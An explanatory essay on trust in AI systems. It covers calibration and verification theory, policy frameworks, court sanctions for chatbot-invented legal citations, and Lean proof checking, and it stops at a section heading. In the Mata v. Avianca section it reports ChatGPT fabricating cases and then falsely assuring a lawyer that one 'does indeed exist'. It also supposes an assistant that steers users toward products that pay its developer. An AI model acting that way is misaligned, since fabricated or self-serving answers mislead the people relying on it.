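# Principles for managing trust in AI systems: verification, accountability and calibrated reliance

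## What it means to trust an AI tool, and the three principles

Managing trust in an AI system means deciding when to act on what the system produces, and on what grounds. Suppose an office manager wants to cancel a software subscription that costs the firm $10,000 a year. The forty-page contract renews automatically unless the customer gives notice in time. The manager uploads it to a chatbot and asks how much notice the firm has to give. The chatbot's answer is 30 days, so the manager sets a reminder for six weeks before the renewal date and doesn't check the contract. If the notice period is actually 90 days, the reminder comes too late and the firm pays for another year of software it doesn't want.

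Trust is the manager's expectation that the chatbot got the number right. Trustworthiness is how far the chatbot and its makers deserve that expectation. Reliance is acting on the number, as the manager does by setting the reminder and closing the file. People often use "trusting the AI" for all three, which is fine unless one is present without another. For example, a manager with serious doubts about the chatbot may still rely on it because the deadline is today.

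The usual definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with autopilots, factory controls and other automatic systems. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". It treats reliance as behaviour and links the two with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if nothing prevents it. But an operator may trust a machine and have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. How often people use a tool is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust it.

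Trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing being trusted, and it can be absent even when trust is strong. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification. The patients very likely trusted Alemi, but would not have done so had they known about the missing qualification.

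Writers on AI often blur the distinction between trust and trustworthiness. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with AI ethics and found that many used the two terms interchangeably. Of these papers, 108 discussed transparency and explainability, often on the assumption that explaining a system builds trust in it, but the evidence for that was mixed. Even when an explanation does increase trust, this is an improvement only if people previously trusted the system less than it deserved.

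### Matching trust to capability

Lee and See used the word calibration for the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can actually do. People can trust a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* showed overtrust when they failed to step in after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A related term, automation bias, means the tendency to follow an automated system without enough scrutiny, and lawmakers have since written it into rules on human oversight. Lee and See used the word distrust for the opposite problem, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. The harm from distrust is easy to overlook because there is no accident to draw attention to it.

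A person's trust can be about right on average and still be of little use, so Lee and See added two more measures. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Someone who feels equally comfortable with a tool that errs once in a thousand times and one that errs once in ten has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the tool or a particular moment. A person whose trust has high functional specificity trusts one function of a tool while doubting another, and high temporal specificity means that trust changes when the situation does.

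Functional specificity is probably harder to achieve with a chatbot than with an autopilot. An autopilot has named modes, whereas a chatbot takes requests to translate a text, do a sum or interpret a contract in the same box and answers them all in the same fluent style. The user therefore gets no signal when moving from a task the tool does well to one it does badly. Temporal specificity is also difficult because a supplier can replace the underlying model overnight.

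Calibrated reliance applies Lee and See's idea to behaviour rather than attitude. It means relying on a tool for a kind of task as much as its measured performance on that task warrants. Appropriate reliance is a stricter standard, because it requires a person to accept each output that is right and reject each one that is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance and rejecting a right one is underreliance, and researchers have built formal measures of both. If the chatbot gets 98 contracts in 100 right, relying on it most of the time may be sensible. But the office manager could be perfectly calibrated and still lose the $10,000, because this contract may be one of the two that the chatbot gets wrong.

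### The three principles

Three principles recur in advice on when to act on AI output. Verification means checking an output, or a claim about a system, against something other than the system's own statements. Accountability means ensuring that a person or organisation has to explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Calibrated reliance means relying on a tool for each kind of task only as far as its record on that task warrants.

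Verification works even if nobody has tested the tool and nobody could sue the company that made it. The manager can find the termination clause in the contract and read it. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure doesn't count, since whatever caused the first mistake may well cause it again. Verification doesn't help when there is nothing to compare the output with in time, as with a forecast, or when checking the work takes as long as doing it.

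When the person affected can't check an AI tool's output and the tool has no track record yet, they can still rely on accountability. For example, a patient can't check a tool's reading of their scan. Accountability doesn't directly make that reading correct, but it gives the hospital or supplier a reason to take care beforehand and gives the patient a way to seek redress afterwards.

The case for calibrated reliance is strongest when an AI tool produces outputs too quickly or in too large a volume for anyone to check them all, and when a remedy for an error would come too late. People can then at least use a measured error rate to judge what to expect from the outputs they don't check, provided someone measured it on similar work.

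*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found a correlation of 0.01 between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). About 67% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, while 37% agreed that they generally trust the answers. Trust and checking were self-reported, with one question for each, and most respondents were young students in technical subjects. Dropping five people who gave the same answer to every question moved the correlation to −0.12, still statistically indistinguishable from zero. A strong tendency for people who trust chatbots more to check them less looks unlikely in this group, but a mild one is quite possible.

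An older experiment that Lee and See cite measured behaviour, and its result is more surprising. When a machine's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53% of its failures, while low scorers caught 19%.

### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody checks everything, and nobody should. Whether a particular check is worth making is a matter of ordinary expected-value arithmetic with four quantities:

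- p, the chance that the output is wrong;
- d, the chance that the check catches the error if there is one;
- L, the loss avoided by catching it;
- c, the cost of the check.

Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With a check, the user pays c for certain and still bears the errors that slip through, which cost p × (1 − d) × L on average. Subtracting one from the other leaves a saving of p × d × L, so the check is worth making if

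p × d × L > c

Suppose the office manager's chatbot misreads 2% of contracts, a careful reading would catch nine in ten of those errors, the loss from a missed error is the $10,000 renewal, and the reading costs $50 of the manager's time. The expected saving from reading the contract is 0.02 × 0.9 × $10,000 = $180. That is well above $50, so the manager should read it, even though the chatbot is right 98% of the time.

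The answer can easily change. If the manager is tired and skims, taking just as long but catching only one error in five, the saving drops to $40 and the check is no longer worth making. At these prices, a check has to catch at least a quarter of errors to be worthwhile. If the manager reads carefully but the subscription is only $2,000 a year, the saving is $36, and the manager does better to accept the chatbot's answer without checking it. The break-even subscription is about $2,800 a year.

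The arithmetic assumes the check never raises a false alarm, but a real reviewer sometimes rejects a correct answer, and the cost of those mistakes should be added to c. It also treats a 2% chance of losing $10,000 as equivalent to losing $200 for certain, which is reasonable for a firm that can absorb the loss but wrong for one that the loss would bankrupt. The biggest difficulty is that users rarely know p.

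The tool's record matters here, and an example puts a dollar value on Lee and See's point about separate functions. Suppose the 2% is an average. Four contracts in five state the notice period in one place, and the chatbot gets 0.5% of those wrong. In the fifth, a later amendment changes the period, and the error rate is 8%. A careful reading saves $45 on a simple contract, less than the $50 it costs, and $720 on an amended one. A manager who knows only the average will read every contract, for a net gain of $130 each. One who knows both rates, and can tell at a glance which contracts have amendments, will read only those. That takes a fifth of the work and yields a slightly higher net gain of $134 per contract, averaged over the whole pile.

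It also matters who bears the loss L. Suppose the manager works for an agency that handles other firms' contracts, and a missed deadline costs the client $10,000 and the agency nothing. For the agency, L is zero, so no check is worth making, even though a check would leave the agency and client together $130 better off. If the client can make the agency pay, the agency has to count L when it decides whether to check, which is much of the practical case for accountability.

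### Where the principles appear in policy

Governments wrote down versions of these ideas before chatbots were widely used. In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. The first four of its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; and robustness, security and safety. Under the fifth, accountability, those who build, deploy or operate AI systems should answer for their proper functioning, each according to its role, and keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable "to enable analysis of the AI system's outputs and responses to inquiry".

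The OECD moved the passage on traceability into the accountability principle when it revised the text in 2024. By then, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. The Recommendation isn't legally binding, though members make a political commitment by adopting it. It also falls short of full accountability, because the fifth principle covers being able to explain but not who judges the explanation or what happens if it is bad. Those matters are left to national law, contracts and professional bodies.

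The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that develops measurements and standards, published the American counterpart, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The first is validity and reliability, meaning that the system does what its intended use requires and keeps doing it. The other six are safety; security and the ability to recover from attacks and failures; accountability and transparency; workings and outputs that people can understand; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

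NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. It defines validation as producing objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, which is verification applied to a whole system instead of a single output. It also wants accuracy figures to come from tests that represent the conditions of expected use. Calibrated reliance depends on such figures, since an error rate measured on tidy test documents is a poor guide to performance on forty-page contracts with amendments. NIST also says that "Accountability presupposes transparency". People cannot judge conduct they have no means of seeing. NIST adds that the characteristics can conflict, for instance when the more accurate system is harder to interpret, and leaves the choice to people who know the context.

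NIST is replacing the 2023 text. In July 2025 the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft successor for public comment, called SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. SI stands for "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI in general. The picture accompanying the announcement still shows the four activities NIST organised version 1.0 around: govern, map, measure and manage.

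Both lists describe the qualities that trustworthy systems and their makers should have. They give little guidance to people who use these systems, such as an office manager with a contract and a chatbot.

### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Many philosophers would object to the phrase "trust in AI". On the view that Durán and Pozzi set out, trust is reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or a sense of responsibility in the one who is trusted. A driver whose car won't start is disappointed, but someone whose friend has given away a secret is betrayed and can fairly demand an explanation or an apology. On this view, a chatbot owes nobody an apology, just as a car doesn't, so people can rely on AI systems but make a category error when they speak of trusting them.

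*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) collects several arguments that the concept of trust can apply to AI. Its authors work at Google, which sells such assistants. One argument is that trust in a machine can derive from trust in the people who designed it, tested it or vouched for it. Another is that many users know they are dealing with software but still experience the relationship as one of trust, which leaves them open to harm if somebody misuses the technology. The third is that relying on something means counting on its regularity, and AI systems are often too opaque and changeable for that. Manzini and colleagues argue that because uncertainty is part of what makes trust necessary between people, the concept can apply to these systems too.

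The third reply is weaker than it looks. The weather is also unpredictable, and nobody thinks it can betray us; an unpredictable machine may simply be one to rely on less. The first reply is stronger because it places the extra factor in people and companies, where it can exist. Duenser and Douglas describe a similar "duality of trust", with reliance on the technology and trust in its supplier. They add that the choice of words matters, because if people come to see an AI system as morally responsible for its decisions, its developers can more easily deny responsibility themselves.

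Trust in the supplier depends on more than a tool's error rate. Manzini and colleagues conclude that users need grounds for believing that an assistant and its developer are competent and have aims that fit the user's own. A shopping assistant might be excellent at finding products and still steer users towards those that earn its developer a commission. Manzini and colleagues also note that where a person can't know the other party's motives, some philosophers would replace trust with confidence, which comes from outside safeguards such as certification and law.

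Other accounts omit the extra factor. Durán and Pozzi describe one in which trusting an AI system just means relying on it without monitoring it. By that definition, the office manager trusted the chatbot by leaving the contract closed, and would have trusted it less by looking. Most of Pyae's respondents would count as distrustful, including those who said they trust chatbots. Lee and See's definition fits ordinary usage better here because it requires only an expectation of help under uncertainty, which a person can have and still read the clause. It also requires no goodwill from the machine, and neither do the three principles, since they concern outputs, records and people's conduct.

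Psychologists, by contrast, study how people actually trust. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, draw six principles from that research. Trust in AI is inferred; trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour are distinct; trust concerns both morality and performance; and it is specific to the agent, variable between individuals and strategically motivated. These principles describe trust and give no rule for when to rely on a tool. The one about morality bears on the philosophers' dispute because it suggests that people bring moral expectations to machines, whether or not they are entitled to. Everett and colleagues treat whether people should trust machines as a separate question, and argue that answering it means reflecting on what kind of world such trust would help to create.

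## Invented court cases and the lawyer's duty to verify

Court filings are a good first test of verification because few statements are easier to check than a legal citation. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and each citation gives a decision's location. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 in volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. Anyone can look up that page and see whether the decision is there. Lawyers have nonetheless filed hundreds of papers citing material that a chatbot made up, and courts have responded by specifying what a person who signs a filing has to check.

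### What the lawyers filed in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim as too late, since the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel, gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers needed earlier decisions to support their argument that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that two-year period. Judge P. Kevin Castel's June 2023 sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca* describes how they tried to find them.

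Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had about thirty years' experience, all of it in state courts by his own account. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, and he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue the point, then to "provide case law", then to "show me more cases". It produced excerpts from decisions, and Schwartz quoted from them without having the full text of any. He looked for the full text of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, but couldn't find it, and a different case appears on the page where it should have been.

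Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for style but didn't look up any of the cases. He trusted Schwartz's work because they had been colleagues for more than 25 years. But their firm practised mainly in state courts, and this question concerned a treaty and federal bankruptcy law. People make the same mistake with chatbots when they assume that reliability on one task carries over to another.

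Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. Castel couldn't find several of them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca and Schwartz then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, including one from an invented decision that cites itself as precedent. At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist", but this reply was no evidence that the case was real.

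Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He wrote that there is nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, but he penalised the lawyers for bad faith because they had avoided learning the truth and had made misleading statements after others questioned the cases. If they had owned up in March or April, he wrote, the record "now would look quite different". He also dismissed Mata's claim, as the legal news site Above the Law reported.

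### From one judge's order to written rules

These lawyers broke a duty that predates chatbots. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, to the best of the signer's knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Courts and professional bodies have since worked out what that inquiry involves when a lawyer uses a chatbot for research.

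In June 2025, England's High Court decided two cases on false citations together. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a barrister had cited five non-existent decisions in a housing claim against the council. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on research that the client had done with AI tools. The judges held that lawyers must check AI research whether they did it themselves or took it from someone else, and referred the lawyers involved to their regulators. They also found that guidance alone was not enough, and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure people follow it. Israel's High Court has also rebuked a lawyer for relying on hallucinations, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026).

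The main national guidance for American lawyers is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024. It tells lawyers to understand the capabilities and limitations of any AI tool they use and to verify its output. How much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's earlier experience with it gives "a reasonable basis for relying on its results". Mississippi's bar copied that passage word for word, and an article in the National Law Review calls it wrong.

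The general idea is hard to fault, since a list of possible questions for a witness doesn't need the scrutiny that a brief does. The objection has more force against the part about experience, because one lawyer's experience is a very small sample. Suppose a lawyer has checked 50 citations from a tool and found them all genuine. The tool could still be getting 6% of its citations wrong, since a tool with that error rate would produce 50 genuine citations in a row about one time in twenty. At that rate, and if the errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one false one about 70% of the time. To be reasonably sure that the risk for the whole brief is below 1%, the lawyer would need to find about 6,000 genuine citations in a row, from a tool that its supplier hadn't changed in the meantime. A single lawyer can't build that record, but an organisation that tests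 tools for the whole profession could.

The New York State Unified Court System left less room for judgement about invented material. Its *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added 22 NYCRR Part 161 to the court rules, in force since 1 June 2026. Part 161 permits lawyers and parties to use AI to prepare court papers. They shouldn't have to disclose this, because a signer's duties are the same whatever tools the signer used.

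Part 161 also offers a model rule that individual courts may adopt. Under the model rule, anyone who prepares a paper with AI must understand what the tool can and can't do, review the paper carefully and check independently that none of the cases, statutes or other material in it is invented. A signature certifies that this review took place and that the paper contains no invented material. The court may impose a sanction if either is untrue. A notice to lawyers from the New York State Unified Court System presented the review duty as part of the new rule itself, but in the signed order it appears only in the model text. It therefore binds people only where a court has adopted it. The older duties of signers apply in all of the state's courts.

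The model text is stricter than what came before in two ways. Castel's penalty rested on bad faith, whereas a signer under the model rule risks a sanction for a failed review alone. Under Rule 11, a signer certifies to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, while a New York signer certifies without that qualification that the filing contains no fabricated material. The text also doesn't relax the duty for lawyers with good tools or long experience. It is narrower in that its specific requirement concerns fabrication. If a lawyer cites a real case for something it doesn't hold, the older rules against frivolous arguments may apply, and the model text has no provision on cases the lawyer should have cited but didn't. Another state's 2026 rule change, mentioned in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately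 cited".

### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar who teaches in Paris, began collecting court cases involving AI hallucinations in April 2025. His AI Hallucination Cases database had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin counts a case when a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. He generally excludes cases with only allegations, and the database misses any fakes that nobody noticed. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. A separate count of suspected and confirmed cases in Britain reached 100 in October, according to Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

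The number of these cases grew very fast in 2025 and now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, lawyers may be no more careful than before.

Some of the decline may disappear as more cases are found, though. Those four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases for the years before 2026. But the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). If the quarters are based on decision dates, Charlotin probably found most of the other 250 or so later, and the counts for recent quarters will grow in the same way.

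Charlotin himself doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The legal software company Clio makes a similar point in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, counting about 955 documented cases among roughly 40 million filed in US courts since January 2023, or one in about 42,000. That rate is reassuring about the courts as a whole, but a lawyer can learn almost nothing from it about the risk in a particular AI-drafted brief, because most of those 40 million cases may have involved no AI, and nobody knows how many fake citations went unnoticed.

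### What a lawyer would have to know

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) is the most thorough study of these duties. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court and the University at Buffalo, reviewed the rules, ethics opinions, reports and training materials that govern AI use in New York's courts and found the same three instructions throughout. Each corresponds to a concept from research on trust in automation.

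| Legal duty | Matching concept | What the lawyer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's capabilities and limitations | Calibration | How well this tool does this kind of task |
| Verify in proportion to tool and task | Functional specificity | Where the tool is strong and where it is weak |
| Review before filing | The decision to rely | Whether this particular output is right |

Williams argues that the duties together require appropriate reliance, which one can measure by how often a reviewer accepts correct output and how often the reviewer catches incorrect output.

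These rules match the principle of appropriate reliance well but not completely, because courts punish overreliance but not underreliance. A lawyer who rejects a sound paragraph because a chatbot wrote it has relied on AI too little but has broken none of the rules. That could change. A New York bar task force has raised the possibility of a duty to use AI, under which a lawyer would have to justify rejecting its work as well as accepting it.

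Williams then uses engineering risk analysis to work out what evidence the duties require. A lawyer has to know how often a tool fails at a task (p in the checking rule), how severe the failure is (L), and how likely someone is to detect it before it does harm (d). These three can vary independently. A misspelled word is easy to spot and hardly matters. A fabricated citation can lead to a sanction but takes a minute to detect. If a brief misses the one decision that settles the question, the client may lose, and a reviewer may read the brief several times without noticing anything wrong.

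Williams finds that studies of legal AI have measured how often particular tools fail at one point in time, but not how serious the failures are or how easy they are to detect. The New York State Bar Association concedes that independent studies and benchmarks aren't available, but still tells lawyers to vet their tools for reliability and accuracy. The state court system bars its judges and staff from using general-purpose chatbots for legal research and writing. When its technology division approves another tool, that means the product is technologically safe to use, not that it performs a given task well.

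Williams argues that legal institutions have substituted procedure for evidence, relying on written policies, training courses, private trials of a tool, and mandatory human review. These are easy to audit and give the impression of diligence. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed hallucinated material. The court ordered the lawyer to take training courses on AI tools. In Williams's view, the policy failed because it required verification without specifying how much this tool and task needed.

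*Withers* is a weak example for this argument. A lawyer who ignores an instruction to verify would probably ignore a table of error rates too. Lawyers also don't need an error rate for fabricated citations, because checking every citation is easy enough to do every time. The argument is much stronger for the rest of a lawyer's review. A lawyer with five hours to review a forty-page draft has to choose between checking the quotations, checking the descriptions of cases and searching for missing cases, without any measurements of where this tool tends to go wrong.

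In at least one area, courts have relied on measured reliability for more than a decade. In large lawsuits, software sorts through the documents that each side must hand over. Lawyers label a sample by hand and use it to estimate the software's recall, the share of relevant documents it finds, and its precision, the share of its selections that are relevant. If a collection contains 1,000 relevant documents and the software selects 1,000, of which 800 are relevant, both figures are 80%. This method works because the collection is fixed and a person can label a sample at reasonable cost.

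Williams adds that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents, since each one is unique. That can't be entirely right, because the paper also calls for failure rates by task, which are statistics. A lawyer can use a failure rate to estimate how many of a hundred similar briefs will be flawed, but not to determine whether a particular brief is sound.

### Errors in the text and errors of absence

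The most useful distinction in Williams is between errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission, such as a false citation or a misquoted source, appears in the output, so a reviewer can compare it with the record. An error of omission is the absence of something that should be in the output.

*Mata* shows how easy the first kind can be to catch. Anyone who looks up 925 F.3d 1339 finds another case there, which is enough to show that the citation is false. At a minute per citation, a brief with 20 citations takes 20 minutes to check. Free Law Project, a US non-profit, offers a free lookup tool for single citations and a service for software developers that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations.

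Suppose ChatGPT had given Schwartz ten genuine decisions, all accurately described and all supporting the argument that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, but had left out a later ruling by a higher court that rejects it. Checking the citations would have turned up no errors and no sign of the missing ruling. To find it, Schwartz would have had to search the case law himself, which is the job he had given to ChatGPT. A New York judge whom Williams cites says a major problem with AI-generated filings is that they ignore binding appellate decisions.

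A brief can also misdescribe a real case. The fake *Varghese* opinion does this several times. For example, it cites *In re Rimstat* to support its bankruptcy argument. The citation leads to a real case, but Castel found that the case concerns penalties for lawyers' misconduct. Catching this error requires reading the case carefully, because a lookup tool would only confirm that it exists. At perhaps a quarter of an hour per case, that would increase the checking time from 20 minutes to five hours.

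Courts now see more of these errors. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants complained of invented quotations in a brief. The other side's lawyer admitted to using an AI tool without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version the next day. That version no longer had the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases.

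Williams's claim that reviewing the output can't catch omissions "even in principle" is a little too strong. A lawyer who knows the field may notice at once that a leading case is missing. Citators, commercial services that track what later courts did with a decision, can lead from a case in the brief to the ruling that overturned it. The opposing side also has good reason to look for what the brief left out, although by then the client's position has already suffered. But all of these depend on knowledge or searches from outside the draft, which supports Williams's main point that rereading the draft, however carefully, isn't enough.

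Redoing the search also uses up the time the tool saved. Williams lists four other options for a lawyer who can't spare that time: turning down the task, doing it without AI, using AI only for the parts that are easy to check, or checking what can be checked and accepting the remaining risk. The last is probably the most common, and it is the one where error rates matter most.

### Error rates, old and new

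Two findings are often cited in this debate. A 2024 study found that general-purpose chatbots answered 58% to 82% of questions about case law incorrectly. Another, published in 2025, found that commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. The UNC Law Library was still citing the second range in June 2026. But suppliers have replaced the underlying models since these studies, so lawyers can't rely on either range to estimate how often a current product is wrong.

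The measurements from 2026 concern other questions. In one experiment that Williams summarises, law professors compared AI answers with other law professors' answers and generally preferred the AI's. They were judging which answer would be better for students, so the result is little help in estimating how often either was wrong. The legal AI company Harvey tested AI-written briefs and found, as Hicks reports, that even the strongest models sometimes concede points unnecessarily, drop strong arguments from earlier filings or rely on decisions that courts have set aside. Checking citations cannot reveal the first two kinds of error.

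In a third test, a Princeton group studied whether AI can check citations. They planted errors in legal briefs and had AI systems look for them. The best system at finding errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The systems reliably caught non-existent cases and mismatched names but did much worse with wrong page references and misdescribed cases.

Those false alarms matter more when fewer citations are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 citations in the test were wrong. The best detector would then catch about 8 of them and also flag more than 8 sound ones. In an ordinary brief with 2 wrong citations in 100, it would catch one or two and raise about nine false alarms. After going through several such lists, a lawyer will be tempted to stop reading them.

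The same test complicates Charlotin's explanation for the decline in cases, because newer models didn't always hallucinate less than older ones. The explanation and the test result could both be right, because suppliers can connect an unchanged model to a database of real decisions. Free Law Project now offers such a connection for several popular assistants. An assistant that looks up cases before answering may invent fewer of them even if the model itself is no better. But none of the 2026 tests gives a lawyer the error rate of a current product on the task at hand, which Opinion 512 seems to assume is available.

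### Whether the old duties are enough, and who pays

Many lawyers say that none of this calls for new rules, because the duty to check existed before ChatGPT and a citation lets anyone look up the case for free. New York's court system takes much the same view in Part 161, which bases its model rule on existing law and declines to require disclosure.

For invented cases, the argument is sound but incomplete. A lookup would have exposed every fake case in *Mata* and in a New York foreclosure appeal that NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes. The defendant's opening brief in that appeal cited six non-existent cases. When the other side pointed this out, the defendant answered with more fakes, then filed a reply that admitted "a serious error" and contained still more, for a total of 23. The rules and tools for checking were already available. But a duty to check works only if people carry it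 out, and the more than 800 cases involving lawyers show that a fair number don't, even with their reputations at stake.

The argument fails for misdescribed and missing cases, where a lookup reveals no error. For this reason Bryan Garner, who writes on legal language, calls *Mata* "the easy case" in retrospect. If tools continue to invent fewer cases, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that only a careful reader or a fresh search can catch.

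Judge Castel lists who is harmed when a lawyer signs a filing without checking its citations. The opposing party spends time and money exposing the fakes, the court loses time it needs for other work, and the client may miss out on arguments based on real precedents. The signer saves perhaps 20 minutes. Sanctions are meant to shift some of the burden back to the signer, but a $5,000 penalty shared between two lawyers and a firm may not cover even the other side's legal fees for the hours spent searching for the cases.

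People without a lawyer are in the worst position. In New York, they have the same duties as lawyers when they sign a court filing, and where a court has adopted the model rule, they make the same certification. Many have nowhere else to get help. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems. Williams also cites a study of 1,600 federal complaints in which the share with text flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. A chatbot can make an incoherent complaint readable, so simply telling these people to avoid AI would deprive them of useful help.

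People who represent themselves can look up a citation on a free website without legal training. Judging whether the decision supports a point does take training, and finding a decision that the chatbot missed takes more, while commercial citators require a paid subscription. Judges sometimes make allowances. In a case that Thomson Reuters describes, the court offered a self-represented defendant the chance to correct a filing with fake citations, and turned the defendant down only after the defendant insisted that the court was wrong about the AI. Legal aid organisations, which might otherwise do the checking for such people, have been advised to track their tools' error rates themselves. Each organisation would be repeating, with a small sample and little money, work that one well-funded tester could do for everybody.

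Courts could take over the check, at least for invented cases. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson at Princeton, raises that possibility, and its test suggests that software is good at detecting such cases. A court could run every new filing through a lookup service and send back a list of the citations it couldn't find before the other side spent time on them. Someone would still have to look at each listed citation, because a genuine decision may be missing from the database, but a person without a lawyer would learn of the problem while there was still time to fix it.

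## Computer-checked proofs: verification without trust in the author

A judge can use a lookup tool to check whether a cited case exists, but not whether the argument that rests on it is sound. In mathematics, a computer can check the entire argument. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person reading 10,000 lines a day would need more than four years to finish it. The communities around Lean and its main library certified it as correct the next day, without having to trust Alpöge or Claude.

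### How a proof checker works

A proof in Lean consists of a formal statement of the claim, in a notation where every symbol has one exact definition, followed by a file of steps. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows by the rules of logic from definitions, axioms or earlier results. The kernel rejects the proof if any step is wrong or missing, so a proof can't skip an awkward case.

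Hardly anyone writes all the elementary steps by hand. People and AI systems write short commands, and other parts of Lean expand these into steps for the kernel. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Even if the software that expands the commands has bugs, or the author is careless or dishonest, the kernel will reject a bad proof as long as the kernel itself works.

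The lecture *Introduction to Lean* has a very small example:

```
theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := by decide
```

"Four" is only a name. The statement is 2 + 2 = 4, and "by decide" tells Lean to check it by calculation. Lean defines the whole numbers by counting up from 0, and it defines addition with two rules. Adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged, and adding the number after b to a gives the number after a + b. The second rule makes 2 + 2 the number after 2 + 1, and 2 + 1 the number after 2 + 0. The first rule makes 2 + 0 equal to 2, so 2 + 2 is two places after 2, which is 4. The two sides agree, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the author had typed 5 instead of 4, the calculation would have returned false and the proof would have failed.

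The kernel has confirmed that 2 + 2 = 4 follows from Lean's definitions, but not that "+" stands for what people mean by addition. If somebody had mistakenly defined "+" as multiplication, the kernel would still accept the equation, because 2 × 2 is also 4.

### What the reader still has to trust

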